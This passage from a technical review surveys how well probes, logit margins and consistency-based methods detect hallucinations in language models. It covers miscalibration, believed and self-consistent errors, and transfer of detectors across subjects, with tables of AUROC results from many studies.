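The scores for MIND and SEP differ most, probably because the two teams trained them differently. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained both using measures of the model's uncertainty, without hallucination labels, while Li and colleagues trained both directly on the labels. *PARALLAX* also used TruthfulQA's ready-made answers, while OpenHalDet used the model's own.

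OpenHalDet makes it easier to compare detectors but is less useful for comparing subjects. Its categories are mostly kinds of task, with no separate results for law, medicine or history, and they also differ in format, length and base rate.

### What a fair comparison reports

A study that compares detection accuracy across subjects should report:

- results from several datasets per subject, with similar question formats and document lengths
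- who wrote the answers and how they got their labels
- the number of hallucinated and sound answers for each subject and model, and the margin of error for each score
- AUROC within each subject and model, before any averaging
- the score of a baseline that sees only the text and, for pooled results, of one that knows only the subject
- whether the detector trained on hallucination labels, whether any document appears in both the training and test sets, and how the researchers chose the direction of the scores

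## How well a detector reads what the model holds

Even in a fair comparison, a detector can be inaccurate on a subject because it reads the model's hidden states badly. Those states contain some information about whether a claim is true, and readout quality is how much of that information the detector's score reflects. Researchers can't measure this directly because they don't know how much information is there, but they can compare several readouts on the same answers and labels. If one readout is far more accurate than another, the subject can't be what limits the weaker one.

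### From hidden state to answer

Suppose a model has to answer YES or NO when asked whether a claim is true. Each layer computes new hidden states from those of the layer before. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final word position to give every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logit margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO:

m = u · h

Here *h* is the last hidden state, and *u* is the model's fixed weights for YES minus its weights for NO. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES when *m* is above zero and NO when *m* is below zero.

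Detail disappears at each step. Even in a small model, *h* contains about a thousand numbers, while *m* is one number and the answer is a choice between two words. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) uses a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell to show that no step can carry more information about the truth than the one before it. Anyone who has *h* can calculate *m*, so the best detector that starts from *h* must do at least as well as the best one that starts from *m*. The same is true of *m* and the answer, because anyone who has *m* can work out the answer.

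The argument also holds between layers, provided the detector reads the hidden states at every word position, because together those states determine everything the later layers compute.

A real probe, though, falls short of the best possible detector. It usually reads one word position in one layer, and it may do better in a later layer. Villuri and colleagues found that probes on a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored at most 0.60 up to layer 4 but 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16 onward. The early layers as a whole contained at least as much information, but only in the later layers was it in one place and in a form that a simple probe could use.

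### Why a probe's score is a lower bound

A probe can miss information even in the layer it reads. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained probes on neuron activity in four models as they answered medical questions. In one layer of BioMistral 7B, a medical model, a probe that used all 14,336 neurons scored 0.769, while probes that used 500 randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.807. The full layer includes every neuron the smaller probes used, so it must contain enough information for a score of at least 0.807. The larger probe probably did worse because its extra inputs gave it more chances to fit noise in the training data.

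A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. A probe may also score well by picking up features that tend to accompany answers labeled as hallucinated, such as the wording of the answer or the difficulty of the question, so a high score doesn't prove that the model contains the correct information.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues built a test in which every label is certain. They took 30 logical structures of 8 to 16 steps and used versions of each on 20 topics, which gave 600 arguments. A model saw each argument's premises twice, once with the true conclusion and once with a false one, for a total of 1,200 trials. Each false conclusion differed from the true one by a single edit, usually a change from positive to negative or the reverse.

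Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, answered YES in all 1,200 trials. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, and a detector that used its answers would have an AUROC of 0.5. Changing the order of the two options made no difference.

The researchers then trained a probe on 29 of the 30 structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The probe's AUROC was 0.964. The logit margin, which needs no training, scored 0.887, so about five-sixths of the probe's advantage over chance was still present in the logits, one step before the answer.

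The model lost the rest of the information at the last step, where it used zero as the cutoff. False conclusions usually had lower margins than true ones, but every margin was above zero, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above it, so the cutoff could not separate true conclusions from false ones.

Moving the cutoff from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers fitted the cutoff on 29 structures each time and tested it on the remaining one. They got the same 81% without any labels by placing the cutoff at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are true. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the cutoff. It brought the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 82%, while the ranking of the trials by margin stayed largely the same. Letting the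 model reason at length before it answered raised accuracy further, to 90%.

The table compares three sizes of the same model.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
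| Accuracy with a fitted cutoff | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

In the two larger models, the margin contains nearly all the information the probe can extract, and the cutoff is already about right. The 8B model does worse than the 4B model on free answers because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO.

These results matter most for detectors that rely on a model's stated verdict, as many language-model judges do. A constant offset doesn't change the AUROC of a detector that ranks claims by their margins, but it can greatly reduce the accuracy of one that uses only the YES or NO. The offset also changes with the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUROC changed much less. A judge could therefore do badly on one benchmark just because of how the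 researchers worded the question.

The probe's 0.964 also needs some care, because a probe still scored 0.817 when Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and showed the model only the conclusion. Whether a conclusion follows can't be determined without the premises, so this probe must have relied on how plausible the conclusion sounded or how it was worded. Negated sentences were especially easy to spot. The best evidence that the model had used the premises comes from false conclusions that kept the same words but swapped who did what. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

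### Three diagnoses

When a model's answers are no better than chance, the margin and the probe can help locate the problem. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different cutoff or a better prompt |
| Misaligned | About 0.5 | High | A detector that reads hidden states |
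| Absent | Low | Low | Possibly nothing that relies on this model |

In a misaligned model, the hidden states contain the verdict, but the weights that produce the margin don't extract it. A model can be both miscalibrated and misaligned. On the logic questions, Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, with a small misalignment that accounts for the gap between 0.887 and 0.964.

The paper's abstract describes this case as "undetected", which is more accurate than "absent". A probe's score is only a lower bound on what the model holds, so a different probe might still find something.

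The three diagnoses also don't cover every failure. When the researchers asked models to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, which means the ranking was almost perfectly backwards. Reversing the scores would fix this, but no choice of cutoff can.

### The maze test

In the second task that Villuri and colleagues designed, plausibility can't be used to tell true claims from false ones. An ant starts at the center of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model must judge whether a given pair of coordinates is the ant's final position. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so the coordinates alone aren't enough to judge the claim. A probe given only the coordinates scored 0.500.

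Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, even with 1,600 trials. The model had apparently failed to work out where the ant was, so there was almost nothing for either readout to detect. Detection failed even though every label is right and anyone can verify the claims in seconds with a pencil.

On paths of two or three steps, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin's advantage over chance was less than half the probe's, so a new cutoff could recover only part of the information the probe detected. In the logic test, most of the information reached the margin, so the amount that does evidently depends on the task.

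### When the answer's appearance is enough

Most hallucination detectors are applied to text that a model has written freely, where it is harder to argue for probes. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves and used two strong language models to grade whether those conclusions were correct. They compared probes with a baseline that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness.

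For the 4B model, the ten features scored 0.947 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 under a lenient one, while the hidden-state probes scored 0.818 and 0.837. Adding the hidden states to the ten features did not improve the scores. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognize without access to the model's internals.

The probes looked better with labels based on keyword overlap, which partly reflect an answer's length and wording. With those labels, the probes scored 0.856 and the ten features scored 0.870. The researchers argue that a high probe score doesn't show that a model has hidden knowledge unless the probe also beats a baseline that uses only the text. They don't conclude that hidden states are uninformative when models write freely.

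The study is limited to artificial puzzles in English and to models with at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems have. Its labels are exact by construction, which is rarely possible in law or history. Many wrong labels would pull the scores of both the margin and the probe toward 0.5, which could look just like missing information.

### Evidence from factual questions

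The idea that models hold information their answers don't show predates this study. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated at the words that give the answer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place for a probe to read is "Hartford", but many earlier probes read the last word of the response.

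The table shows AUROC for three readouts of the same answers from Mistral 7B. Winobias tests whether a model can identify which person a pronoun refers to. The "model's own rating" row uses the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was true.

| Readout | TriviaQA | Winobias | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own rating | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Probe at the last word | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
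| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Which tasks look hard depends on how the detector reads the model. The model's own ratings do not detect errors in mathematics or pronouns. A probe at the last word scores 0.08 lower on mathematics than on pronouns, while a probe at the exact answer scores the same on both. These tasks have known answers, so unverifiable claims do not explain the low scores.

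Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the idea a precise definition. For each question, they measure a model's knowledge as the share of answer pairs that a scoring method puts in the right order:

K = pairs with the correct answer ranked higher ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

K measures internal knowledge when the scores come from a probe on the hidden states, and external knowledge when they come from the model's output probabilities, including its rating of its own answer. The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. Internal knowledge was on average 40% higher than external knowledge in relative terms, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

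For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the list of candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

Villuri and colleagues argue that the model's output scores already contain most of this hidden knowledge, but a badly placed cutoff obscures it. That explanation fits their logic test but not the results in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a cutoff doesn't change. The gap in *Inside-Out* is closer to misalignment. Recalling facts may differ from checking logic, or the simple output scores that Gekhman and colleagues used may have missed something. Either way, a detector that relies on a model's rating of its own answers could do poorly on factual questions even when the hidden states contain better information about which answers are correct.

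### Whether more complex probes help

A more sophisticated probe might find information that other probes miss, but *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* argues that a simple one is usually enough. The paper subtracts the average hidden state of sound answers from the average hidden state of hallucinated ones to get δ, the direction in which hidden states shift when an answer is hallucinated. The simplest probe measures only how far each hidden state lies along δ.

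The table shows AUROC averaged over three datasets and three models of about 7 billion parameters each. Regularization keeps a probe's weights small so that the probe fits less noise.

| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Logistic regression without regularization | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with regularization | 0.952 |
| Small neural network | 0.952 |
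| Average of regularized probes from five layers | 0.954 |

The researchers also built twelve more complex alternatives to regularized logistic regression. The eleven that can be compared directly scored between 0.680 and 0.890. Several discard part of the hidden state to test which parts matter, so these results don't show how regularized logistic regression compares with the best published methods. Still, adding regularization to logistic regression improved the score, while switching to a neural network did not.

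The paper also reports that detection falls to chance (0.499) once δ is removed from the hidden states. Without δ, the hallucinated and sound answers have identical averages, and logistic regression fitted to two groups with the same average gives every input a weight of zero. It would therefore fall to chance even if other information remained. The neural network didn't improve on logistic regression, which is better evidence that the useful pattern is simple.

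A larger concern is that these probes are applied to ready-made pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, which can differ in wording. When the researchers applied δ, the direction learned from ready-made answers, to 817 answers that Qwen2.5 7B wrote itself, the AUROC was 0.477, about chance. They didn't test a probe trained on the model's own answers, which could still do well.

Choosing which word and layer to read is a bigger problem when models write their own answers. *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) found that the best place to detect Mistral 7B's errors about film roles was the first word of the response at layer 14. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, AUROC was about 0.07 lower there than at each model's own best place.

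The ACT-ViT detector uses the hidden states from every layer and word instead of choosing among them. It arranges them in a grid, shrinks the grid to a fixed size, and processes it with the kind of neural network used for images. Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, its AUROC averaged about 0.03 higher than that of the best earlier method for each combination, with differences ranging from 0.006 lower to 0.071 higher. A simpler network given the same grid often did worse than an ordinary probe. On TriviaQA answers from Mistral 7B, ACT-ViT scored 0.843, about the same as the 0.85 that Orgad and colleagues got by locating the exact answer first.

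More recent designs have brought similarly small gains. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, October 2026) introduced LOTUS, which summarizes the highest and lowest values in each layer and compresses the result. LOTUS beat ACT-ViT by at most 0.05 in six of eight settings and lost on TriviaQA with both models. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the probe of the same name in *PARALLAX*, gained only 0.008 by replacing a basic neural network with a more complex one. Its AUROC also depended on the layer. For Qwen2.5 7B on questions from the web, AUROC peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then declined toward the output.

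These probes partly detect how difficult the question is. With the same model on TriviaQA, Bhatnagar and colleagues reached 0.873 using only the question and 0.940 using the answer as well. Sharma and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing correct and incorrect answers only within the same question. On TruthfulQA answers from Qwen2.5 7B, this lowered ACT-ViT's AUROC from 0.854 to 0.785. A probe that only recognized difficult questions would have fallen to 0.5, so most of ACT-ViT's ability remained. Recognizing difficulty is useful for deciding which answers to check, but it can make a probe seem better at judging individual claims than it is.

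Better probes have so far done little to close the gaps between datasets. For Mistral 7B, ACT-ViT scored 0.97 on the sentiment of film reviews and 0.70 on HotpotQA questions with supporting documents. That difference is about nine times the probe's average gain over earlier methods. Without the documents, its HotpotQA score was 0.84, and the pattern was the same for the other two models. The documents make the answers easier for a person to check, yet the probe detects errors less accurately when they are included. One plausible reason is that the documents eliminate many errors caused by missing knowledge, and the remaining mistakes in reading or reasoning may leave a weaker signal in the hidden states.

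### Probes on medical questions

The medical study by Vankadaru and colleagues shows how much the scores of one kind of probe can vary within a single field. Its headline scores range from 0.767 to 0.863. The published totals imply that each score was calculated on four datasets combined. Hallucination rates differ widely between these datasets. For Meditron 7B, the rate was 74% on MedQA and 5% on the automatically generated questions in PubMedQA. The second row of the table gives the AUROC, calculated from the published counts, of a detector that uses only the dataset each question came from.

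| Test | BioMistral 7B | Meditron 7B | PMC-LLaMA 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, all datasets | 0.808 | 0.796 | 0.767 | 0.863 |
| Dataset name only | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Probe, MedMCQA | 0.722 | 0.612 | 0.600 | 0.859 |
| Probe, MedQA | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.586 | 0.785 |
| Probe, PubMedQA (generated) | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.778 | 0.974 |
| Probe, PubMedQA (expert labels) | 0.868 | 0.852 | 0.719 | 0.834 |

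For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the probe's combined score is barely higher than the score from the dataset name alone. When a probe is trained and tested on a single dataset, the dataset name can't raise its score. These single-dataset scores range from 0.582 to 0.974, and a single AUROC for "medicine" would hide most of that variation. The scores for the generated PubMedQA questions are less certain because those questions produced only 89 to 340 hallucinations per model.

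The researchers also couldn't use the signal to correct the model's answers. Changing the activity of the neurons most closely linked to hallucination didn't work significantly better than control changes, such as altering random neurons, in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. A probe can evidently detect information that the model doesn't use, or doesn't use in that form, to choose its answer.

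MedQA gives the clearest comparison because all four models answered the same exam questions, and every question has an answer key. The probe still scored about 0.58 on Meditron and PMC-LLaMA but 0.785 on Llama 3.1 8B, a general model that also made far fewer errors. Verifiability can't explain a difference between models on identical questions. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA may hold less information about whether their answers are right, or the probe may read them less well. Logit margins for the same questions could help distinguish these explanations. If the margins scored well above 0.58, the models would hold information that the probe misses, but a low score would leave both explanations open.

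## Errors that leave no trace in the model

A low probe score can also mean that the model contains no trace of the error, which Villuri and colleagues call the "absent" case. If a model learned a wrong date in training, it may process that date just as it does correct ones. Even a perfect probe of that model would then miss the error, though anyone with the right reference book could spot it.

### Errors that a model believes

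Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, define a model's belief in a claim as a probability:

belief = P(claim is supported | everything the model computes while processing the text)

An ideal probe would output this probability. Nobody can build one, but the definition divides unsupported claims into two groups. If the model's belief in a claim is below a chosen limit, which must be under 0.5, a good enough detector could find the error from the model's internal state. If the belief is higher, the model may not contain the information needed to recognize the error.

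*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that training data inevitably contain errors and half-truths. If a model's training data repeated many times that goldfish forget everything within seconds, and never corrected this misconception, the hidden states would probably look much as they do for a true claim about goldfish. The misconception would then be a believed error. But people often mention famous misconceptions to correct them. A model trained on the corrections too may hold evidence against the claim even when it repeats the claim, and a probe could use that evidence. A wrong founding date that one local history website copied from another is more likely to escape detection, because nobody has written a correction.

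Believed errors put a ceiling on AUROC. Suppose a share *s* of the errors in a subject look exactly like correct answers inside the model, and a detector ranks all the other errors perfectly. It can only guess at the errors that look correct, so:

highest AUROC = 1 − s/2

If *s* is 20% in one subject and 60% in another, the ceilings are 0.90 and 0.70, even if every claim in both subjects is easy to check and every label is right.

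Real errors are rarely so clear-cut. Tong and colleagues attributed 48% of the errors on TriviaQA to wrong knowledge, and they note that a model can make such errors confidently and consistently. If none of these errors left a trace, a probe would score 0.5 on them, the level of chance, and at most 0.76 overall. SAPLMA scored 0.840 on TriviaQA in the same study. If the researchers sorted the errors correctly, SAPLMA must have averaged at least 0.67 on the wrong-knowledge errors, even if it ranked all the others perfectly. It may have reached that score partly by recognizing difficult questions.

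The D-Score itself is a detector that measures how widely a text's hidden states spread. It treats them as a matrix with one column per word position, and counts the directions whose strength (the singular value σᵢ) is not far below that of the strongest direction:

D-Score = number of directions *i* for which σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ

Here τ is a fixed tolerance. A claim that conflicts with the model's other information is expected to add directions. On FAVA, a set of annotated model outputs, the D-Score had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67 with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

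Raimondi and colleagues then tested whether errors the models believed were lowering the score. They asked each model whether each text was hallucinated, then removed the hallucinated texts it failed to recognize. AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.639 to 0.655 for Vicuna 7B, but stayed at 0.63 for Llama 2 7B. The researchers conclude that much of the detector's inaccuracy comes from errors the model cannot recognize. However, only one of the three models improved clearly, and its test used just 118 texts, for a margin of error of about ±0.09. A model's stated verdict can also differ greatly from what its hidden states contain, as it did for the Qwen model that always answered YES.

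### Errors that a model repeats every time

Another way to look for believed errors is to find wrong answers that stay the same across repeated samples. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer self-consistent if the model gives it without any randomness and 15 random samples all have the same meaning.

The table averages their AUROC results over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Each test mixes correct answers with only one kind of error, and the researchers trained separate probes for each kind.

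| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| Model's rating of its own answer | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.909 | 0.807 |
| Probes on that model and a second one | 0.937 | 0.864 |

Semantic entropy falls furthest, but much of that drop follows from how the errors were chosen, as it did in the study by Darshan and colleagues. It scores below 0.5 because these errors hardly vary between samples, while some correct answers do. The probes need only one answer, so their drop from 0.909 to 0.807 is better evidence that self-consistent errors look more like correct answers inside the model than other errors do. Self-consistent errors still leave some trace on average, since 0.807 is well above chance.

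Tan and colleagues compared versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 to 72 billion parameters and versions of Llama with 1 to 70 billion. They found that as models get larger, they make far fewer errors that vary between responses to the same question, but the number of self-consistent errors stays about the same or rises slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of errors, which could make detection harder as models improve. The researchers did not determine the causes, but they suggest misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training.

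### What a second model can detect

Different models rarely repeat the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Darshan and colleagues likewise found that whether a question produces a repeated or varying error depends on the model.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to improve detection. They gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average:

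combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

With the weight λ chosen on separate validation data, using the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.807 to 0.864. This closes more than half of the gap to the 0.909 that the first model's probe reached on varying errors.

The next table shows results for self-consistent errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on SciQ. The probe on Qwen2.5 7B alone scored 0.825.

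| Second model | Second model's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weight for the original model's probe was zero.

Every row uses the same questions, answers and labels, and only the model the probe reads changes. If nobody could check these claims, or if the labels were random, switching to another model could not have raised the score. The limit at 0.825 therefore came from Qwen2.5 7B or its probe, not from the subject.

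It is harder to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the probe. On its own, Llama 3.2 3B did slightly worse than Qwen2.5 7B, but adding it improved the combined score, so it contributed information that the Qwen probe did not. A better probe might have found the same information in Qwen.

### The ceiling for consistency-based detectors

In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) estimated the best score possible for any detector that only compares a model's answers with one another. They sampled ten answers to each question and used a small language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how far each answer implies each of the others, giving a ten-by-ten matrix. Semantic entropy and the other consistency-based detectors they studied all calculate a single number from this matrix, so their accuracy is limited by how much information the matrix contains about whether an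 answer is right.

To find out, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the hallucination labels from the matrix, then measured its AUROC on separate samples for three models on SQuAD and TriviaQA. In all six cases, the best existing detector's AUROC was very close to the trained network's, which suggests that a more sophisticated formula would improve detection little.

This ceiling is an estimate, because a different network or more training data might extract more information from the matrix. It also applies only to detectors whose sole input is the matrix, which records whether answers agree but not their content. A detector that reads the answers could exceed it.

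Adding a second model's answers raised the upper limit on detection accuracy. When Llama 3 70B was the second model, the maximum gain in AUROC averaged 0.10 on SQuAD, 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Even a weaker second model could help. Asked who first sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)", Llama 3 70B named Elkie Brooks in nine of ten answers, while Mixtral 8x7B gave the correct answer, Chris Rea, all ten times. On a scale from 0 to 1, average disagreement was 0.18 among Llama's answers but 0.92 between the two models' answers.

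Xue and colleagues also tried to save computing time by consulting the second model only when the first model's answers disagreed moderately with one another. This approach accepts the most consistent answers without a check, so it misses any self-consistent errors among them. That may be why they had to consult the second model on 72% to 87% of questions to keep 95% of the gain.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) studied consistency across prompts and concluded that detection techniques "detect consistency, not correctness". On some benchmarks, including the medical test Med-HALT, they found more than 50% inconsistency. Consistency is still useful where correct answers are stable and errors vary, but whether this is the case can differ between subjects for reasons unrelated to how easily people can check the claims.

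### Wrong answers despite the right knowledge

A model may also give a wrong answer when it can produce the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, divide hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is of its answer:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

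A believed error that the model learned in training would usually be an "uninformed guess" in this scheme, because that category includes memorized mistakes.

To sort the errors, the researchers asked three models each question six times. They counted a question as known if the model got it right every time and as unknown if the model got it wrong every time. On TriviaQA, about 66% of questions were known and 30% unknown. They then asked the known questions again with different prompts, and the models got 3% to 14% of them wrong. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when prompted to be truthful and accurate.

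The researchers tested this distinction by adjusting the models' hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions but only 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The difference supports the distinction, although most errors on known questions remained.

Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions came with high certainty, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. Methods that rely on certainty did much worse on these errors than on hallucinations in general, while ordinary probes did only slightly worse. An error made with high certainty can therefore still leave a trace in the hidden states.

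ScientistQA is a harder test of the same problem. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built its 2,925 questions from pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both scientists, then one fact that rules out only one of them. They also asked about that fact in two separate questions, one for each scientist. The table shows five of the eight settings they tested. Newer versions have since replaced the models used.

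| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers when it knew both facts | Share of errors where it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |

Across the eight settings, the models answered both separate questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases where they chose the wrong scientist. The shares were highest for Gemini, which made the fewest errors. It answered both separate questions correctly in 97% of all cases, so most of its errors had to be among those cases. In every setting, the models erred less often when they answered both correctly.

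Hu and colleagues tested detectors only on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. None of the three hidden-state detectors or the three uncertainty-based detectors scored above 0.657 on the full set. Limiting the test to questions for which the model had learned both facts raised the best hidden-state score to 0.730, but the scores of the other two hidden-state detectors barely changed. A model can therefore have learned the facts that contradict its answer without its hidden states clearly indicating that the answer is wrong. When given the scientists' profiles, MiniCheck could check the same claims almost perfectly.

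*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that hidden states reflect whether a model is drawing on its stored knowledge, not whether the result is true. Detectors therefore perform poorly when an error comes from the same recall process as a correct answer. These errors were more common for widely known topics. If that holds generally, a model's errors about a famous person could be harder to detect from its hidden states than its errors about an obscure one, even though a reader could check them more easily.

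### How accuracy changes with the size of the reading model

If missing information limits a detector, using a model that knows more should improve detection. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band et al., 2025) tested this with Llama models of four sizes. The researchers split long answers into claims, gave each claim to a model and trained a probe on the resulting hidden states. The training claims covered a range of topics, and the test claims came from biographies. The table shows the probes' AUROC.

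| Reading model | Claims from its own text | Claims from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.736 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.745 | 0.691 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.758 | 0.708 |

The middle column is hard to interpret because each model wrote different text and made different errors. In the last column, one model wrote all the text, so the rise from 0.625 to 0.708 comes from the readers and their probes. At least 0.083 of the smallest model's shortfall was therefore not due to the subject matter. But the improvement is slow, at about 0.04 for each tenfold increase in model size.

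The middle column eases the concern that larger models' errors will be harder to detect. Self-consistent errors may make up a larger share of their errors, but AUROC still rose slightly with model size.

The best probe for detecting hallucinations in a text is not always one on the model that wrote it. On text from Llama 3.1 405B, probes on the 70B and 8B models scored 0.773 and 0.767, compared with 0.758 for a probe on the 405B model itself. These differences are small, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.01 on each score, but they suggest that model size is not the only factor in how well a probe detects hallucinations.

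### Errors in the same words as correct answers

A detector that uses only the text has less information. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined confident errors from Apple's on-device language model. A classifier that used only features visible to the user, such as length, scored 0.55, which the study found equivalent to chance. Comparing five sampled answers outperformed any signal from a single answer, by 0.194 AUROC on TriviaQA and 0.108 on GSM8K. Many of the model's errors must therefore have varied between samples, even though its stated confidence averaged about 99%.

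Some detectors use embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent texts. Training gives related texts similar embeddings. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, Marín (2026) predicts that the angles between embeddings cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one with the same vocabulary, topic and sentence structure. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" relate to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" in much the same way, although the correct answer is easy to look up.

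Marín describes this as a working hypothesis and tests it on 817 pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA. A detector based on the direction from question to answer scored 0.535, about chance. However, ranking answers by their similarity to the question scored 0.365, because false answers tended to be closer to it, and reversing that ranking would give 0.635. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731. Marín attributes that score to writing style, since the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more cautious. This is plausible, but the study did not repeat the test with answers matched for style. The results support the view that one way of using embeddings is limited, but they do not prove that embeddings contain no useful information.

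The same study found large differences between subjects. One person without expert knowledge wrote wrong answers to 212 questions from memory, and Marín measured how often the correct answer was closer to the question than the wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The correct answer was closer for 87.8% of questions about how things work in the world, but for only 56.9% of questions with answers in a standard technical format. A wrong explanation of the gene-editing tool CRISPR used terms from protein folding, which moved its embedding away from the correct answer's. A wrong explanation of a database command kept the usual technical wording, so its embedding changed little, even though a programmer could check the claim in seconds by running the command.

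## Whether a detector trained on one subject works on another

A trained detector can do badly on a subject just because its training examples came from a different one. Suppose a probe trained on trivia scores 0.59 on medical questions, and the same kind of probe scores 0.80 on them after training on medical examples. The medical errors were detectable, and the first probe scored 0.21 lower because of its training. Unverifiable claims can't explain that difference, because both probes were tested on the same claims with the same labels.

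To isolate the effect of training on a different subject, a study has to keep the model, test answers and labels the same and change only the training set. Many transfer studies instead compare a probe's score on its original dataset with its score on a new one. A drop in score can then also come from other differences between the datasets, such as answer format or label quality.

### Medical questions with and without medical training

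In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) trained one set of probes on BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions, and another on general questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. They tested both sets on BioASQ. The table gives AUROC averaged over four open models with 2 to 30 billion parameters.

| Probe | Trained on BioASQ | Trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|
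| SAPLMA | 0.799 | 0.587 |
| MIND | 0.762 | 0.523 |
| QAOD, with question features | 0.841 | 0.705 |
| QAOD, without question features | 0.776 | 0.755 |

Training on a different subject from the one tested accounts for about half of the gap between SAPLMA's 0.587 and a perfect score. Any of the other causes could account for the rest.

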